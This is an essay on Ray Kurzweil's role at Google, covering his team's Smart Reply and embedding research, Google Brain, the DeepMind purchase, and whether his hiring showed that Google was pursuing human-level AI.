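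It is hard to tell how much of this work was Kurzweil's own. He is listed among the 13 people who built Talk to Books, but he and Bernstein credit Brian Strope and Yunhsuan Sung with leading development of the core search technology. Both also co-wrote the 2017 Smart Reply paper and the Universal Sentence Encoder paper. Kurzweil's name is at the end of the author lists, where the head of a research group often appears, and that position does not show who had which idea.

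### Later use of the training method

The most lasting part of the group's work may be its method for training Smart Reply, which it called "multiple negatives". Sentence Transformers is a popular software library for making embeddings, and its *Loss Overview* says developers commonly use "MultipleNegativesRankingLoss" to train the best-performing models. *Generalistic or Specific Embeddings, Which is Better?* (2026), a paper on searching for medical codes, gives a formula for this loss that matches the group's 2017 formula, except that the library's version divides the scores by an adjustable number called the temperature.

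Researchers still use other pairs in the batch as wrong answers because this takes so little computation. According to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026), larger batches generally improve the results, as the Smart Reply group had found when it went from 25 pairs to 50. But a large batch, according to the survey, is also likely to contain some "wrong" answers that are actually right. For example, if two people in a batch answered an invitation with "Sounds good", the method would penalise the model for matching either reply to the other invitation.

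Kurzweil's group is not always credited with this method, and it may not deserve all the credit. *GRACE* (2025), a paper on training embeddings, cites Karpukhin and colleagues (2020) for using other pairs in the batch. The library's documentation lists "InfoNCE" and "in-batch negatives loss" as other names for a variant of its loss, and these names come from separate lines of research. The 2017 paper applied the idea early and successfully at a very large scale, but the matching formulas do not show that later researchers got it from that paper.

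### Language work by other Google teams

Much of Google's most influential language research in these years came from outside Kurzweil's group. The most important example is the Transformer, the basis of nearly all large language models. Ashish Vaswani and colleagues, most of them at Google, introduced it in a 2017 paper that Kurzweil did not co-write. Within a year, Kurzweil's group was using the Transformer to produce sentence embeddings, while the large language models that followed used it to generate text.

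The 2017 Smart Reply paper relied on ideas from elsewhere in the company. It cites a 2013 paper by Tomas Mikolov and colleagues for an efficient way to learn word embeddings. The original Smart Reply, which it improved on, used a method that Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le published in 2014. All of them worked at Google at the time. The 2017 paper also describes similar systems as "revolutionizing" machine translation, citing a Google translation paper that Kurzweil did not co-write either.

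Kurzweil's group seems to have contributed to Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish a sentence while someone is typing an email, but the feature was not the group's product. Smart Compose has to predict new text after every keystroke, ideally within a tenth of a second, whereas Smart Reply only selects from an existing list. Wu (2018) announced the feature in *Smart Compose*, on behalf of Google Brain, and wrote that it built on technology developed for Smart Reply, without specifying which version. The people he credited include Strope, Sung and Rami Al-Rfou, who all co-wrote the 2017 paper, but not Kurzweil.

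### Kurzweil's position in 2026

Kurzweil was still at Google in September 2026, nearly 14 years after he joined. Subsense (2026), a press release from a company developing brain-computer interfaces, called him "a principal researcher and AI visionary at Google" and announced that he had also become Subsense's product and vision advisor. In November, a short caption in Fortune introduced him as a futurist, a researcher and an advisor to Subsense without mentioning Google, but that is weak evidence that he had left.

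*AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Subsense wants people to inhale charged nanoparticles, which would travel from the nose into the brain. A cap with magnetic coils would then control the particles to stimulate neurons or read their activity. The plan is quite close to Kurzweil's old forecast that tiny machines would connect the brain to the internet in the 2030s. At the launch event, he said of the smartphone, "Ultimately we want to merge [it] with the brain."

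His job is to advise on the company's long-term plans, including what the technology could do beyond medicine. Subsense had raised $27 million but was still experimenting on mice and had not begun human trials. The cap it showed at the event was a non-working mock-up.

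## Did the hire show that Google was pursuing human-level AI?

Some people who wrote about the hire thought Google was trying to build human-level AI, some thought it wanted a better search engine, and others thought it wanted publicity. Most of them were guessing from Kurzweil's reputation and a short announcement. What Google and its leaders said and did about AI without him is better evidence.

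### Ambition, search or publicity

The website Singularity Hub took the hire as a sign of large ambitions in December 2012, as did the technology journalist Steven Levy in April 2013. The opening summary of Slashdot's *Ray Kurzweil Joins Google As Director of Engineering* likewise suggested that "machine learning and language processing" was another way of saying "quickening the singularity". One reader replied that the first phrase was reasonably plain English and the second was "pretentious gibberish".

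In a July 2014 New York Times column, *Silicon Valley Sharknado*, Dowd (2014) wrote that Kurzweil was "running a Manhattan project" to make AI match human intelligence by 2029. The original Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed more than 100,000 people, whereas Kurzweil led one team. He had also made his 2029 forecast long before he took the job, and nobody seems to have reported that Google adopted it as a deadline.

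Other writers saw a search company hiring someone who knew about language. Owano (2013), in *Google's Ray Kurzweil revs up search focus with AI vision*, presented the job as a plan for a much more sophisticated search engine. Despite its headline, PhoneArena's *Ray Kurzweil joins Google, the Singularity really must be close* is about Android. It predicted that Kurzweil would work closely with the neural network behind Google's voice search and dictation, which also helped select the information offered by Google Now, an assistant app.

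Apple had released its voice assistant Siri in 2011, the same year Watson won *Jeopardy!* Google may have hired Kurzweil partly in response to them, but reports from the time do not seem to have described the hire that way.

The mathematician Cathy O'Neil suspected that Google mainly wanted a famous name. She wrote in her January 2013 mathbabe post, *Singularity Institute and Google*, that the company had reached the stage of hiring "thought leaders" whom nobody could work with but who suited its leaders' agenda. A commenter who said he worked at Google agreed and complained that the company cared too much about looking cool. Another commenter pointed out that Kurzweil had many vice-presidents above him, and that a team of one or two dozen would hardly hurt more than 10,000 other engineers.

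O'Neil also worried about believers in the singularity gaining control of a powerful company, so she did not think the hire was only for show. As evidence, she cited close ties between Google's founders and the Singularity Institute (soon to be renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. She seems to have confused it with Singularity University, the school that Google had helped fund.

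Some of the people who suspected that Google hired Kurzweil for publicity also doubted his technical record. On Slashdot, a reader with experience of text recognition software said his greatest breakthroughs were in self-publicity, and another said researchers had published on hidden Markov models for speech years before he used them. Even if correct, these criticisms don't prove that Google hired him for show. His team went on to build software that people used in Gmail, which a figurehead would not have needed to do, though Google could also have valued the publicity.

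### What people concerned with AI risk said

Many of the early discussions about the dangers of advanced AI took place on LessWrong, an online forum. After Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, a post there titled *Google may be trying to take over the world* listed Google's recent acquisitions and asked whether anyone had had "a polite word with them about not killing all humans". The writer was more worried about the "real experts" Google was now buying than about "prediction geeks", whom he did not name.

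One commenter had been "somewhat concerned" when Google hired Kurzweil, because his popular writings seemed much too optimistic. The commenter worried about how carefully Kurzweil would treat the risks, a concern that would apply even if he was nowhere near building human-level AI.

Others in the discussion distinguished Google's long-term ambitions from the work Kurzweil's team was doing, which most of the press coverage did not. One recalled that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran the Singularity Institute, had suggested in October 2012 that Google did not even have a team working on human-level AI, also called artificial general intelligence (AGI). The reply was that this still seemed to be true. Kurzweil's team was "probably part of Page's long-term AGI ambitions" but was working on language for the time being. These were outsiders with some contacts at Google, so they could have missed a secret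 project, but they had good reason to look for one.

### Page's own statements

Page had been talking about AI for more than a decade before he recruited Kurzweil. From 2000 onward he said that the ultimate search engine would understand everything on the web, and that this would be artificial intelligence. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion quoted him as saying in 2007 that some people at Google were "really trying to build artificial intelligence and to do it on a large scale". He said the purpose was to improve search until it could give the perfect answer to any query. He also thought that very few people were working on this and that it was closer than most people believed.

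If Page thought that perfect search required AI, he could have hired Kurzweil to improve search and also seen the job as a step towards much more capable machines. The modest job description is therefore weak evidence against a larger ambition.

On the other hand, the hire shows little about Page's ambitions beyond what he had already said in public. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, named Google in a paper as an organisation that might one day start an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. In the passage quoted in the discussion, he cites Page's stated interest in "real AI" and Google's funding of researchers, but does not mention Kurzweil. Yudkowsky thought the work was still basic research on algorithms, not an attempt to build such a system within five years.

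By July 2014, Google's other founder, Sergey Brin, was equally open about the long-term goal. Dowd quotes a joint interview with Page in which Brin told the investor Vinod Khosla that people should presume machines would someday "reason, think and do things better than we can". Page predicted an economic "time of abundance" in which people would have more time for their families and interests. The interview came after the DeepMind purchase, so it is weaker evidence about 2012 than Page's earlier remarks.

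### Google Brain and the 16,000-core experiment

Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado of Google and Andrew Ng, then a professor at Stanford University, founded Google Brain in 2011 at Google X, the company's laboratory for long-term projects. *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* described the group's best-known early experiment. Le, Ranzato and colleagues posted the first version in December 2011, a year before Kurzweil joined, and presented the work at a conference in the summer of 2012.

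"Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning" tested whether a computer could learn to detect faces without being told which pictures contained one. The researchers trained a network with nine layers and a billion connections on 10 million images, each 200 by 200 pixels, from YouTube videos.

The network was an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct an image from its own internal representation of it. It was also sparse, meaning that only a few of its units should respond strongly to any one image. With so few active units, it is efficient for a single unit to represent a whole common pattern, such as a face. Another step, called pooling, combines the responses of neighbouring units, so a pattern can move slightly without changing the result much.

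The network was too large for one computer, so the group split it across many machines. They also ran several copies at once on different images, and each copy sent its corrections to a shared set of connection strengths without waiting for the others. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with a total of 16,000 processor cores.

One of the network's units had learned to respond to faces, even when they moved, changed size or turned to the side. Other units responded to human bodies and, more famously, to cats. Le and colleagues then used labelled images to train the network to sort pictures into 22,000 categories. It chose the right one 15.8% of the time, a 70% improvement on the previous record, which must have been about 9.3%. Random guessing would succeed less than 0.005% of the time.

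In *Large Scale Deep Learning at Google*, a post on the blog Educating Silicon from the week of the conference, a Google employee explained why this impressed him. He wrote that for about 20 years faster computers had not helped machine learning much, because the leading methods could not make good use of them. He now thought computing power was the main limit and that researchers had a meaningful chance of reaching "learning abilities comparable to biological systems". He considered the project more important in the long term than Google's self-driving cars, its glasses or the Knowledge Graph. But he noted that the network was wrong about 85% of the time on a very hard test, and that training such networks still involved a lot of "black magic".

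Google's existing image research is much better evidence of ambitious AI work than the hire. Kurzweil was proposing to build a hierarchy that learned patterns for itself, and Google already had one that did this for images. But the suggestion of where this research might lead was only one employee's view, and recognising cats is a long way from human-level AI. Google also had ordinary uses for the technology, such as the speech recognition that PhoneArena described.

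### The purchases of Hinton's company and DeepMind

In March 2013 Google bought DNNresearch, a small company that the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton had started with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. Google's researchers already knew Hinton's work well, and he had given a talk there in 2007. By 2014 Krizhevsky and Sutskever were working in Google Brain, so the purchase looks like an expansion of that team and has no obvious connection with Kurzweil's team.

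DeepMind was a much larger purchase, and its aim was explicit. Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind* quotes the statistician Larry Wasserman, who wrote in 2012 that the company was "trying to build a system that thinks". DeepMind's website more modestly described general-purpose learning algorithms for simulations, e-commerce and games. The company had recently published work on a program that learned to play Atari video games by trial and error, using the screen image and the score.

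Google confirmed in January 2014 that it was buying DeepMind but would not give a price. Reason's *Google To Buy AI Startup* (2014) cites a figure of $400 million from the technology news site Re/code, and Slashdot mentions a report in The Information of more than $500 million. DeepMind had about 75 employees, so even the lower figure works out to more than $5 million per employee. Re/code's sources said that Page led the deal himself and that Google was largely buying talent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Google acquires artificial intelligence firm DeepMind* reported that DeepMind had been hiring people away from companies such as Google and Facebook, and concluded that Google wanted to make its products more intelligent.

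Google's purchase of DeepMind is much stronger evidence of an interest in human-level AI than the hiring of Kurzweil, because Page was personally buying an organisation that existed to build it. Google could have bought DeepMind for its staff without sharing its goal. But according to press reports that LessWrong commenters discussed, Google accepted DeepMind's request for an ethics board to decide how it could use the technology, which suggests it at least took DeepMind's ambitions seriously.

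### One plan or separate decisions?

| Event | Date | People most involved | Technical approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Brain | 2011 | Dean, Corrado and Ng | Large neural networks trained on images, speech and text |
| Kurzweil's hiring | July to December 2012 | Page and Kurzweil | Hierarchical hidden Markov models in his book; neural networks in his team's later products |
| Purchase of DNNresearch | March 2013 | Hinton, Krizhevsky and Sutskever, with Google | Neural networks |
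| Purchase of DeepMind | January 2014 | Page and DeepMind's founders | Neural networks combined with learning by trial and error |

Google Brain, Hinton's company and DeepMind had the most in common technically, since all three relied on neural networks. Kurzweil had shown little enthusiasm for neural networks in his book. DeepMind did share his interest in learning from neuroscience, but that interest was common among AI researchers and does not imply a joint plan.

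Page is the main link between the hiring of Kurzweil and the purchase of DeepMind, but in both cases he seems to have taken an opportunity that came from outside Google. Kurzweil approached him with an idea for a company. Elon Musk may have prompted the DeepMind purchase by boasting to Page about his own investment in the company, according to *Book review*, a LessWrong article about Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine*. DeepMind also had funding problems. Peter Thiel, who had invested in 2010, declined to invest more in late 2012, and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, disliked spending time on fundraising.

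There seems to be no evidence that Kurzweil had any part in the DeepMind purchase. The closest thing is a Slashdot comment by an admirer who said that if Kurzweil thought DeepMind was worth buying, he would bet the same way. The admirer was only supposing that Kurzweil had been asked. Millicosm's *Book Review*, another article about Mallaby's book, says DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg introduced Hassabis to a scene that included people like Kurzweil. But Mallaby, as quoted in *Book review*, writes that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd", and shared acquaintances would not have given Kurzweil a role in the deal anyway.

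Google also did not organise these teams as one project. Google Brain and DeepMind stayed separate until April 2023. If Page had hired Kurzweil to lead an effort to build human-level AI, Kurzweil would have been an obvious choice to run DeepMind, but a commenter in the LessWrong discussion relayed a report that DeepMind would work under Jeff Dean in the search division.

Google could still have had a loose strategy. Page might have supported several approaches because he did not know which would work, and taken opportunities as they came with a long-term goal in mind. But a general willingness to spend money on AI would also explain these events, and no known document from the time describes them as parts of a plan to build human-level AI.

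### How commentators joined the events together

Some writers were already combining these events before Google bought DeepMind. Kurzweil Library's April 2013 article *Deep learning* opens with Kurzweil's meeting with Page, although Kurzweil had planned to use methods other than deep learning. A reader could easily have concluded that Google had hired him to lead its work on neural networks.

The DeepMind purchase made the connection much more popular. Business Insider's *Google To Buy Artificial Intelligence Company DeepMind* cited Kurzweil's hiring as an example of Google's growing focus on AI, and Slashdot's summary said the purchase fitted the emphasis on AI that the hire had "underscored". Both claims are reasonable, but a company can become more interested in AI without trying to build human-level AI.

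Other lists were even broader. New Atlas grouped DeepMind with the robot maker Boston Dynamics and Nest, a smart home device maker that Google bought for $3.2 billion, in a "flurry" of purchases. The LessWrong post also included Google's new life-extension company, and its writer asked whether Google was trying to make *Accelerando*, a science fiction novel about the singularity, come true. In July, Dowd described Kurzweil's forecasts, Google Brain and DeepMind in a few paragraphs about the coming of intelligent robots.

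Google Brain would have been a better place to start the story of Google's pursuit of human-level AI, since it predated both Kurzweil's hiring and Google's purchase of DeepMind. The version that starts with Kurzweil caught on because he was the best-known of the people involved, and he had predicted a date for human-level AI and vividly described what would follow. Once Google owned DeepMind, hiring him looked like the first step.

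### Books and court records up to 2026

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the AI company he co-founded in 2015, made some of Page's private views public, though mostly in Musk's words. *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026) reports Musk's testimony that Page predicted in 2015 that AI would bring utopia and called Musk a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life. In Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk says that he asked Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be fine as long as AI survived.

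Musk described his argument with Page, a former friend, about 11 years after it happened, during a lawsuit in which he wanted to explain why he had helped found OpenAI. He also owned a rival AI company. The argument took place more than a year after Google bought DeepMind. Even if Page held the same views in 2012, they would show what he thought about the distant future of AI, not what he had asked anyone at Google to build.

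The published emails also don't help much with the earlier period. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* begins on 25 May 2015, when Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Musk that if AI was coming anyway, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". The Verge's list of trial exhibits (2026) starts with a June 2015 exchange between the same two men. By then, Google's rivals clearly thought it might build very powerful AI, but they were reacting to a company that already owned DeepMind.

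In pre-trial testimony in September 2025, reported by PC Gamer, Musk said Page ended their friendship because OpenAI had recruited Sutskever, who had come to Google with Hinton's company. This shows how much Page valued Sutskever.

*Book review* says, in its account of Mallaby's book, that Facebook offered more money for DeepMind than Google did, but Hassabis turned it down because Mark Zuckerberg did not see that AI was more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. He chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. The review also says that Google's founders understood the future of AI better than Sundar Pichai, who later succeeded Page as chief executive. This is good evidence that by January 2014, about a year after Kurzweil started his job on language, Google was willing to support a company trying to build human-level AI.
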